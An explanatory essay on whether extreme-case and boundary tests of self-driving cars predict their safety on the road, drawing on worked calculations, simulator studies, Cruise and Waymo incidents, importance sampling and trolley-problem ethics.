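Whether the car could have avoided the crash matters to an engineer who wants to improve its defensive driving. But even an avoidable crash doesn't show how the car handles ordinary merges, because a car that can't dodge an attacker may still merge well among drivers who follow the rules.

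### Tyres and sensors at their limits

Tyres can supply only a limited force, which accelerating, braking and turning all share. A car travelling at speed v round a bend of radius r accelerates sideways at v²/r. If it also speeds up at a rate a, it keeps its grip only if

√(a² + (v²/r)²) ≤ G

where G is the most the tyres can manage, roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road and often much less on a wet one.

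In the merge where the car under test starts 20 metres from the merge point at 5 m/s, suppose the last stretch bends with a radius of 20 metres. The simplest safety rule requires only that this car reach the merge point first. If the other car starts 39.4 metres away at 15 m/s, the car under test must accelerate at its full 2 m/s². It then arrives at 10.2 m/s, and the bend alone requires 5.2 m/s² of grip. If the other car starts 50 metres away at the same speed, the car under test can arrive at 7 m/s and needs only about 2.5 m/s² of grip for turning and accelerating combined.

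On a dry road, both manoeuvres work. If the road is wet and G is 4 m/s², the car slides off the bend in the 39.4-metre case, even if it judged the gap correctly. It can accelerate steadily at no more than about 1.27 m/s², so it can go first only if the other car starts at least 43.8 metres away. Software that ignores grip would fail a test at 42 metres and could pass one at 50. The failure at 42 metres would reveal a real fault, but that fault would cause no harm in gentler merges on the same road.

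Sensor range similarly becomes a factor when the other car is fast. While the car under test accelerates to the merge point, a car approaching at 15 m/s covers 39.4 metres, and one approaching at 30 m/s covers 78.7 metres. If the sensors reliably detect vehicles only up to 70 metres away, the car under test can safely judge every gap in front of the slower car. But even if its decision rule is faultless, it may pull out in front of the faster car at 75 metres, which is too close for a safe merge, because it has not detected that car.

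### Simulators outside their tested range

In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch says that engineers have to check that a simulator behaves like the real world before they use its results as evidence of safety. He adds that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Burton also recommends simulation for situations that are too dangerous to stage on a road. But those are the situations in which engineers have the fewest real measurements to check the simulator against.

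For example, Huai and colleagues report a defect in one widely used simulator that can affect tests. When a tester told another vehicle to drive at 5 m/s and then at 10 m/s, its speed jumped from one to the other without passing through the speeds in between. If the jump takes a tenth of a second, the acceleration is 50 m/s², about five times that of gravity. No real car can accelerate that fast, so developers have no reason to design a driving system to expect it.

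The simulator's defect matters a great deal in a test where the other vehicle suddenly speeds up to close a gap, but not in an easy test where that vehicle holds its speed. A tester could run hundreds of easy cases, find nothing wrong with the simulator, and then blame the driving policy for crashes that the simulator caused in harder ones.

Huai and colleagues avoided this simulator in their own experiments. They also gave each car the exact positions of the others, so no car had to work these out from sensor data. Their tests are therefore better suited to finding planning faults, but can't reveal a failure to detect another car.

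### An emergency brake that hides a bad planner

Many cars have an emergency brake that works separately from the planner and activates when a crash seems close. In a hard test, this brake alone may prevent the crash. In an easier test, the danger may develop too slowly to trigger it in time.

Suppose the planner in the merging car ignores the main road and holds a speed of 5 m/s. Another car approaches on the main road at 15 m/s, and the two cars must never both be within 5 metres of the merge point. When the merging car is 10 metres from the merge point, its emergency system checks the main road once and brakes at 5 m/s² if another vehicle is within 25 metres of that point. When it brakes, the car stops 7.5 metres before the merge point.

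| Approaching car starts at | Its distance when the system checks | With the emergency brake | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 15 m | pass | **fail** |
| 65 m | 35 m | **fail** | **fail** |
| 100 m | 70 m | pass | pass |

The full system passes at 45 and 100 metres and fails at 65. The planner has never responded to another car, but an engineer who saw only the first two results might conclude that it handles both tight and easy merges.

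Switching off the emergency brake in simulation immediately exposes a planner fault that the brake was masking. Engineers can also log which part of the system controlled each manoeuvre, and count a pass as evidence about the planner only if the planner was in control. InterFuser would be a good candidate for this kind of check because it has a separate safety module.

The planner is worth testing alone, even though passengers will never ride in a car without the emergency brake and the combined system is the one that has to be safe. The combined system's pass at 45 metres carries over to 65 only if the brake works there too, and in this example it doesn't.

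### After a crash

Some situations arise only after something has gone wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

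A conventional boundary test could have included the first part of this crash. An engineer could vary how far in front of the car the pedestrian lands and find the shortest distance at which braking still prevents an impact. Below that distance, the engineer would call the collision unavoidable and perhaps discard the test, even though the car's worst decision in this crash came after the impact.

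Some tests end before that decision arises. In Lu and colleagues' DynNPC experiments, the simulation stops as soon as the self-driving car hits another vehicle. This is a sensible way to save time when testing whether the car avoids collisions, but it means the experiments can't show what the car does after one.

In the same experiments, Apollo did fail after two other vehicles collided while changing lanes and stopped well ahead of its car with their brake lights on. Apollo wrongly detected them as one large obstacle in the next lane, lost track of the vehicle blocking its own lane, and failed to stop. It might have handled either vehicle alone, so the unusual arrangement of the two may have mattered most.

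Adjusting the parameters of an ordinary merge does not gradually produce a person trapped under the car. A manufacturer could test merges at every gap from 1 to 200 metres without learning anything about how its software would respond to a trapped person. It has to design separate tests that start just after the impact.

### A whole fleet at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send the company a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

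Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had the cars pull over and park.

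A modest increase in load can turn a harmless queue into a severe one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Waymo's staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, staff can keep up and cars barely wait. If 16 arrive, the backlog grows by 6 a minute, so after 20 minutes 120 cars are waiting and the next car to request help will wait 12 minutes, long enough to block a street.

Each car could behave identically in a small power cut and a large one, so a test with one car and one unpowered traffic light would give the same result however carefully the engineer varied the distances. Finding this fault requires simulating the whole fleet and the people who support it. The cars had handled small power cuts, but those intermediate cases revealed little about a cut that affected almost a third of the utility's customers in the city.

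Self-driving cars can also block one another, as Waymo's did during the power cut, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car in isolation.

Waymo's explanation may not cover everything that went wrong. Fortune reports that some cars stopped in the middle of crossings, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. A long wait for confirmation could explain why a car stays at the stop line, but it doesn't obviously explain why one would enter the crossing and then stop. Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross more decisively. That should reduce requests for confirmation, but the company will still need to know how many its staff can handle.

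### Removing one factor at a time

When a car fails an extreme test, an engineer can find out whether the fault also affects ordinary driving by removing the test's special features and running it again. If removing a feature stops the failure, that feature contributed to it. If the car still fails without any of them, the fault affects ordinary driving too.

Suppose the merging car accelerates at full power whenever the approaching car starts at least 51.4 metres away. That distance is correct on a dry road when the other car drives at 15 m/s. In the extreme test, the other car starts 58 metres away and three things are unusual:

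- The other driver is speeding, at 18 m/s.
- The road is wet, which limits the merging car's acceleration to 1.3 m/s² instead of 2.
- Low sun delays the merging car's sensors, so it holds 5 m/s for half a second before accelerating.

For each combination, the engineer can calculate how far away the other car has to be for the merging car to go first safely. If the merging car needs t seconds to get 5 metres beyond the merge point and the other car travels at w metres per second, the minimum starting distance is wt + 5 metres. With none of the special features, t is 3.09 seconds and the minimum distance is 51.4 metres.

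| Speeding driver | Wet road | Low sun | Distance needed | Result at 58 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 51.4 m | pass |
| yes | no | no | 60.6 m | **fail** |
| no | yes | no | 56.8 m | pass |
| no | no | yes | 55.4 m | pass |
| yes | yes | no | 67.1 m | **fail** |
| yes | no | yes | 65.5 m | **fail** |
| no | yes | yes | 60.2 m | **fail** |
| yes | yes | yes | 71.3 m | **fail** |

In each of three runs, the engineer starts from the case in the last row and removes one feature. The car still fails when the other driver keeps to the speed limit, when the road is dry, and when the sun is behind a cloud. The car passes an ordinary merge with 6.6 metres to spare, but from these three runs alone the engineer could wrongly conclude that none of the features matters and that the car would fail the ordinary merge too.

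Removing one feature at a time misleads here because the car fails either when it is speeding or when a wet road is combined with low sun. Whichever feature the engineer removes, one of those causes remains. Adding one feature at a time to the ordinary case would reveal the effect of speeding but miss the other cause, because neither the wet road nor the low sun is enough alone. With three features, the engineer needs to run all eight combinations to see the whole pattern.

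A shared fault, by contrast, also causes a failure in the ordinary run. If someone had mistyped the car's threshold as 45 metres and the other car started 48 metres away, all eight runs would fail. An engineer who can do only one more run after a failure should therefore remove all the special features at once to see whether the car still fails.

A pass in that run doesn't prove that the fault occurs only in extreme cases. The merging car uses a fixed distance, whatever the other car's speed. If the other car starts 55 metres away, the merging car fails once the other driver exceeds about 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h, when the limit is 54. Many ordinary drivers go that fast. Because speeding comes in degrees, an engineer who finds that it contributes to a failure should also test small amounts of it.

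Each combination may need many runs because driving systems can behave differently when testers repeat the same scenario, which makes individual results unreliable (Huai, 2026). Running a combination 59 times is enough to catch most failures that occur in one run out of twenty, so testing all eight combinations takes 472 runs. Ten features would have 1,024 combinations, so the engineer would have to focus on the most likely ones.

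The same approach works for parts of the driving system. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a tool that replaces components with idealised substitutes in simulation to find which component caused a failure. In the merge, an engineer could replace the car's sensors with a perfect list of positions, which removes the half-second delay without changing the weather. The researchers evaluated the tool on real bugs and on faults they had planted.

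### Extremes that matter for their own sake

Extreme cases can matter in themselves, not only as evidence about easier ones. Many people would say that a car should not drag an injured pedestrian or block a street during an emergency, however well it handles ordinary merges, and they seem to be right. Three weeks after the Cruise crash, California suspended the company's permits to run cars without a driver, and tests of ordinary merges could not have answered the regulator's concerns.

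Researchers who try to exclude unfair tests accept part of this reply. Lu and colleagues write that a self-driving car should stay safe even around drivers who break the rules, as long as their actions are physically possible and leave some chance of avoiding a collision. Li and colleagues keep a separate category of "accidental" test cases, which deliberately go beyond the conditions the car was designed for, to find out which abnormal situations it can still manage and how well it limits the risk.

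Such tests need a different pass criterion. Suppose an obstacle appears 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The car needs 10 metres to stop even if it brakes immediately at 5 m/s², so it will hit the obstacle unless it can steer around it. A criterion that counts only collisions would fail every car that stays in its lane. But a car that brakes at once hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, with 40% of its original kinetic energy, while one that doesn't react hits it at the full 10 m/s. Measuring the speed at impact distinguishes the two cars, and the engineer can keep the simulation running after the impact to see whether each car stays where it stopped.

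## Do results at the extremes predict safety on the road?

A car's pass rate in extreme cases is not enough to predict its crash rate, which also depends on how often the car meets each kind of case. Suppose extreme cases come up once in a million miles and ordinary merges once every ten miles. Car A fails 10% of the extreme cases and none of the ordinary merges. Car B passes every extreme case but fails one ordinary merge in 100,000. Car A would average one failure every ten million miles, and Car B one every million.

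| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme cases per million miles | 1 | 1 |
| Share it fails | 10% | none |
| Ordinary merges per million miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share it fails | none | 0.001% |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.1 | 1 |

Car B crashes ten times as often as car A, yet a tester who ran both through 100 extreme cases would choose car B. The tester would have to run about 300,000 ordinary merges to have a 95% chance of seeing car B fail at least once.

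If the extreme cases are harder versions of the same merges, car B is inconsistent. A tester who knew that both cars were consistent would be right to choose the one with the perfect score.

Without that knowledge, the tester has to add up the risk from every kind of case:

crashes per mile = sum of (times per mile the car meets the case) × (probability that it crashes in it)

Myers and Saigol use this sum in their proposed approval process. A regulator would set a maximum rate for each level of harm. To compare a car with that maximum, the tester needs to know how often each situation occurs in traffic and how likely each combination of speeds and distances is within that situation.

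### Testing rare events often

A tester can make rare cases common in the test and still calculate a crash rate, by giving each result less weight the more its case was over-represented. This is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a case x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs,

crash probability ≈ (1/n) × sum of c(x) · p(x)/q(x)

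The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. Suppose one merge in 10,000 is tight and a car crashes in 10% of tight merges. The engineer runs 2,000 merges and makes half of them tight.

| | Tight merges | Ordinary merges |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 0 |

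The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one crash in 100,000 merges. The engineer would have to simulate about 10 million merges to see 100 crashes in unaltered traffic.

If the car also has car B's fault and crashes in one ordinary merge in 100,000, its true crash rate is two in 100,000. The 1,000 ordinary runs have only a 1% chance of showing the fault, so 99 engineers out of 100 would estimate a rate of about one in 100,000, half the true rate. The hundredth would see a single ordinary crash, which has a weight of almost 2, and would estimate about one in 1,000, fifty times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average, but here hardly any single estimate is close. Importance sampling saves effort only on dangers that the tester knew to make more common.

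### A competency test and a statistical test

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a testing scheme with two parts. The first, which they call a competency test, tests individual driving skills. The second is a statistical test that estimates a crash rate.

In the competency test for cut-ins, the researchers calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, then compare that with how hard people braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1% of those drivers braked that hard, medium-risk if 1% to 10% did, and low-risk if 10% to 80% did. The test uses all three levels, with more high-risk cases than any other kind. It leaves out collisions nobody could avoid and cases that need almost no reaction.

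Liu and colleagues assume that a pass carries over only to similar cases, and that the harder the case, the fewer similar cases it covers. This is more cautious than assuming consistency. But by leaving out the trivial cases, they still in effect assume that the car can handle them, so only the statistical test could catch a failure in those cases.

In the statistical test, the car drives laps of a simulated town among vehicles that imitate human drivers. At each moment, a program calculates what every nearby vehicle might do, how likely each manoeuvre is in real traffic, and how likely it is to cause a crash. The program picks the most dangerous vehicle and makes that vehicle's risky manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally. If the probability that a driver would cut in at that moment is 1 in 1,000 and the program raises it to 1 in 2, a lap in which the driver cuts in gets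 a weight of 1/500. A second change of the same size would reduce the weight to 1/250,000.

The program has no information about the car under test and estimates danger using a model of a human driver, so the test includes more of the situations that are dangerous for human drivers. A fault like car B's, which appears only where a human driver would be safe, still takes a great many laps to find.

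### What the two tests found

In the second part of the study, Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to Autoware.Universe, the current line of the open-source Autoware software. They ran each case three times and failed the system on a skill if it collided in any of the cases for that skill. It passed six of the 14 skills, including responding to cut-ins, following another car and obeying traffic lights. The table shows the eight it failed.

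| Skill | Tests that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Avoiding an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

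Autoware never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere. The two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty, but a skill that looks general to a person can be narrow in software.

In the statistical test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 330 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about one every 330,000 miles. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 of the real drivers it imitated, which makes the comparison more credible. But the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of the other road users, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by faulty sensing. Liu and colleagues published the same crash rate in the first version of the paper in May 2025, so it describes software at least 18 months old.

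The statistical test also found faults that the competency test had missed. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other, so a fixed list of test cases would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

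Another fault involved traffic lights, which Autoware had handled correctly in every competency test. In simulated traffic, it stopped at a green light while turning left and blocked the road behind it. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car facing a red light on the crossing road would keep going. The competency test had no other vehicles, so it could not reveal this mistake.

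Both tests showed that Autoware was far from ready for public roads. But results from one system can't show whether the competency test predicts crash rates. To find out, researchers would have to put several systems through both tests and check whether the ones that pass on more skills crash less.

Liu and colleagues also tried the competency test on a real Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software. They ran five cases with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, and the Tesla passed all ten. These are two of the skills that Autoware failed most often. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, passing them all would rule out only a failure rate above about 26%. The researchers meant the trial to show that the test works on a track, and did not estimate a crash rate for the Tesla.

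### Do most crashes happen in ordinary conditions?

Liu and colleagues argue that testers should not concentrate on extreme cases. They write that over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They cite Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) for that figure, but the paper's text doesn't contain it.

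The figure may come from subtraction. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that about 5% of the automated cars' crashes happened at roadworks or the scene of an earlier incident, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving, which leaves about 93%. For cars with human drivers, the shares were 1.3% and 19.8%. That leaves 79%, so most human drivers' crashes would count as ordinary too.

The data also fit the claim poorly. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved cars with driver assistance, in which a person is still responsible for the driving. The other 1,099 involved self-driving cars, but a person was often at the wheel. In 67 of these crashes, the self-driving car rear-ended another vehicle, and a person was driving the self-driving car in 72% of those. In another 252, a human driver rear-ended the self-driving car.

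A more basic problem is that most driving is ordinary, so most crashes would happen in ordinary conditions even if unusual ones were far more dangerous. If 1% of miles are unusual and 7% of crashes happen on them, the crash rate per mile is about 7.5 times as high in unusual conditions, but 93% of crashes still happen in ordinary ones. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared crashes of automated cars with crashes of human-driven cars, because the numbers of each on the road were too different to compare crash rates directly.

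Ordinary conditions can also include very hard cases. A driver on a dry, straight road may cut in with almost no room to spare, and a crash report that records the weather and roadworks won't include the size of the gap. The 90% figure is a fair reason to test cars on ordinary roads in good weather, but it doesn't show how close the crashes there were to the feasible limit.

Automated cars had 5% of their crashes at roadworks or earlier incidents, against 1.3% for human drivers, but this may not show a particular weakness in self-driving cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding also report that the share was 7.48% higher for driver-assistance cars than for self-driving ones. If they mean percentage points, the shares were about 9% and 1.4%, and self-driving cars hardly differed from human drivers in this respect.

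### Waymo's tests and its road record

Waymo has published results both from extreme tests and from the road. Before it removed the safety drivers from its cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company compared its software with a model of a human driver who is sober, awake and always watching the danger, and so more consistently attentive than any real driver.

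Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, its software had to do at least as well as the model, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. The software met this standard, but Waymo (2022) describes the result only as "comparable or better performance", without giving the number of collisions.

These tests were not meant to produce a crash rate. Kusano and colleagues say they did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. They also used few scenarios that the model driver would pass easily, because both drivers would pass them and the comparison would show no difference. Waymo looks for failures in easy situations by other methods, such as running new software on recordings of earlier drives.

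Driving on real roads also exposed gaps in the list of scenarios. When a safety driver takes over, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 of these simulated collisions, all started by another road user, and found that the existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them. In 46 of those, a vehicle was leaving a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not thought of. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps.

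*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) does report results for both drivers, from a smaller experiment that used 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona.

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

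A difference of two collisions could easily be due to chance. The model also started each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's car had reached, so the experiment compared only last-moment reactions. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, good drivers also avoid conflicts, for example by slowing down when a car starts to edge out of a side road. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model that can simulate such anticipation too.

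The road record is much larger. Waymo calculates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, a reduction that Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts at 82%. Together, the two figures imply that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis compares Waymo with similar human drivers and runs to June. The independent study of 50 million miles also found fewer crashes, with a reduction of 68%, although Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

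Waymo's software did well in extreme tests and then did well on the road. This is encouraging, and it's what we would expect if extreme tests predict road safety, but it doesn't prove that they do.

The tests did not predict the size of the reduction, so 30% would have been as consistent with them as 82%. Waymo also used several other methods to decide when the cars were ready, and any of them could be responsible for the reduction. It tests new software in the same way before release, so versions that do badly are presumably never released, and nobody can check whether they would have crashed more. The software has also changed a great deal since 2022.

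The tests and the road record also measure different things. The tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts, but a car can have far fewer crashes than people by never speeding, drinking or looking at a phone. In an earlier simulation of the Chandler crashes, described by Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. (The match with the road figure is a coincidence.) Some of Waymo's advantage on the road therefore probably comes from starting fewer conflicts, which the extreme tests don't measure.

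A real test of the inference would need both systems that do well in extreme cases and systems that do badly. Researchers would predict each system's crash rate from its results in those cases, then compare the prediction with its actual crash rate on the road. Companies could do part of this without endangering anyone by running old software versions in simulated traffic.

### The freeway closures of 2026

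On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where its cars had driven on them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

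Safety problems halted Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026, though its cars kept running on city streets. Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes that the ban followed a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on a single day, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops.

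A closed lane is physically easy to handle because the car usually has plenty of time to stop or move over. The hard part is probably recognising that cones or a patrol car have changed where the car may drive. The published collision-avoidance tests would not have covered this, because in a closure no other road user does anything surprising. The tests also applied to streets with speed limits of up to 30 mph and excluded freeways. The closures are consistent with those test results, but they show that passing in one part of the operational design domain is weak evidence of how a car will perform in another.

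The freeway incidents also show a limit of the road record. Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to its count of injury crashes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cars enter a construction zone once in a million miles and injure a worker in one of every 50 such incidents. That is one injury crash in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars currently have about 34 injury crashes over that distance, so one more would be impossible to notice. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that a regulator is right to act on before anyone gets hurt.

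### From near misses to crashes

Engineers can also reason in the opposite direction, from milder events to worse ones. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a car produces enough of them to count. Suppose an engineer records the smallest gap in time between two cars in each of 100,000 merges. The gap falls below 2 seconds in 1,000 merges, below 1.5 seconds in 100 and below 1 second in ten. The number of merges falls by a factor of ten each time the threshold drops by half a second. If the pattern continues, the gap falls below half a second in one merge per 100,000 and reaches zero, a collision, in one per million.

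Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers better curves for this kind of extrapolation. Under fairly general conditions, values beyond a high threshold follow one of a few standard shapes, and engineers can fit the right one to the near misses. In the University of York article, Simon Burton recommends using the method to estimate failure rates from more events than crashes alone provide, but he says engineers have to confirm its assumptions by other means.

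The most important assumption is that near misses and crashes have the same causes. Suppose the near misses happen because the car merges into gaps that are slightly too small, and they lead to an estimate of one crash per million merges. If the car also overlooks an approaching car and hits it once per million merges, the true crash rate is two in a million, twice the estimate. The near misses that come from overlooking a car would be too few to notice among the rest.

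The estimate can also be too high. A car that deliberately accepts small gaps and controls its speed precisely may have many near misses and almost no crashes. An engineer can check for both problems by identifying the cause of each near miss and extrapolating separately for each cause, but the total will still omit any cause that has not yet produced a near miss.

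## Can moral dilemmas serve as boundary tests?

The software in a self-driving car reflects priorities as well as skills. It may protect passengers more than pedestrians, for example, or obey a traffic law even when breaking it would be safer. Some philosophers examine these priorities with trolley cases, in which the car must hit one party or another and the outcome of each choice is known. In one case, the car can carry on and kill five pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger. The name comes from Philippa Foot's thought experiment about a trolley whose brakes fail. Its driver can let it kill five workmen or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one.

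A trolley case would be an unfair test of driving skill, because no manoeuvre avoids a death. It can still test a rule for choosing between manoeuvres. Philosophers disagree about whether a rule's answers in such cases are any evidence of how it would work in ordinary traffic. Engineers face much the same question when a car passes or fails a boundary test.

### A counterexample to "minimise harm"

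*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) uses a dilemma to test the rule that a car should always do whatever causes the least harm. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the collision will kill that one person but deflect the skid and save the crowd.

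The rule requires the car to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this demands too much and that the car is allowed to brake instead. If so, something besides the amount of harm matters, probably the difference between killing people and letting them die. One case is enough to refute the rule because it is supposed to hold in every case.

Foot's own examples support the same conclusion. Most people think the trolley driver may steer towards the one workman, but that a surgeon may not kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Both acts kill one person and save five, so a rule that counts only harm can't explain why people judge them differently. Foot argues that the cases differ because the driver kills someone either way, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die.

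A car passes these tests if people judge its choice to be moral, and such judgements are less reliable than a measured distance. Someone who firmly believes in minimising harm could accept that the car should ram the motorcyclist. Judgements also change. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the version in which a bystander diverts the trolley, first thought that diverting it was permissible and later argued that it was wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002).

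Keeling uses the motorcyclist case against De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that such dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use. They wrote that avoiding harm is a driver's main safety goal, and Keeling takes this to mean that nothing else matters morally. But a main goal need not be the only one, so the case refutes a stricter rule than the one they stated.

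### Would a car ever have to choose?

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that a car could be in a trolley case. Such a case requires that the collision be unavoidable, yet that the car have enough control to choose whom to hit. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't choose. If they are working and the car is slow, it may have time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger, while the pedestrian might die. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car may lack the control to choose. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof, since it depends on engineering facts.

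A rough calculation supports part of the worry. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that can brake or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and the car needs to move 2 metres sideways to miss them.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear | Time in which it can steer clear but not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 8.9 m | 0.1 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 17.9 m | 1.1 s |
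| 30 m/s | 90 m | 26.8 m | 2.1 s |

The car almost never has a choice between steering and stopping in a town, but it does on a fast road, so a dilemma is possible at high speed. The two choices may not be equally harmful, though. If a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, full braking reduces the speed at impact to about 12 m/s, which could easily kill the pedestrian. If the car instead steers into a tunnel wall 2 metres to the side, it hits the wall at an angle of only about 13 degrees, and a passenger wearing a seat belt would probably survive.

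*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that the car's best emergency stop is the best response to all such cases. That is a sensible default when the car is the danger. In the motorcyclist case, however, braking lets the crowd die, so adopting a rule that the car should always brake means choosing one answer to the dilemma.

Keeling's main reply is that a case can be useful even if it never happens. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts roughly how real gases respond to pressure and heat. Similarly, a dilemma leaves out most details of a real crash to show which properties of an act make it right or wrong.

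Chemists have measured real gases, so they know when the gas law works and that it becomes inaccurate at high pressures, but nobody can measure whether a moral judgement about a trolley case still holds on an ordinary street.

Himmelreich agrees that rarity is no objection, because with enough driving even rare cases will occur and the software will do something in them.

### From certain deaths to small risks

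*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a heavy truck that suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking.

Unlike the person in a trolley case, the car in this scenario can't know what each choice would lead to. It can't tell how heavy the truck's load is, whether the truck driver will brake half a second before the impact, or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but might accept it if the chance were 1%. They conclude that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. They also point out that the person in a trolley case has to decide alone and on the spot, while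 engineers, lawyers and citizens can decide in advance how the car should respond, taking into account whatever they think matters, including who is legally responsible.

Keeling replies that a decision under risk has two parts, a value for each possible outcome and a rule for combining those values with the outcomes' probabilities. The best-known rule is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each action and choose the action with the highest total. Dilemmas help only with the values, but a car that follows such a rule needs those values.

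Numbers show how far this reply works. Suppose the truck will certainly kill all five passengers if the car stays in its lane. Let p be the probability that swerving kills the pedestrian, and suppose that a death the car causes by swerving counts k times as much as a death it fails to prevent. The car should then swerve if

p × k < 5

Someone who refuses to swerve when the pedestrian's death is certain, but accepts a 1% chance of it, must have a k between 5 and 500. Anyone in that range can give both answers without changing how they reason, so the change of mind that Nyholm and Smids describe doesn't by itself show a difference in kind.

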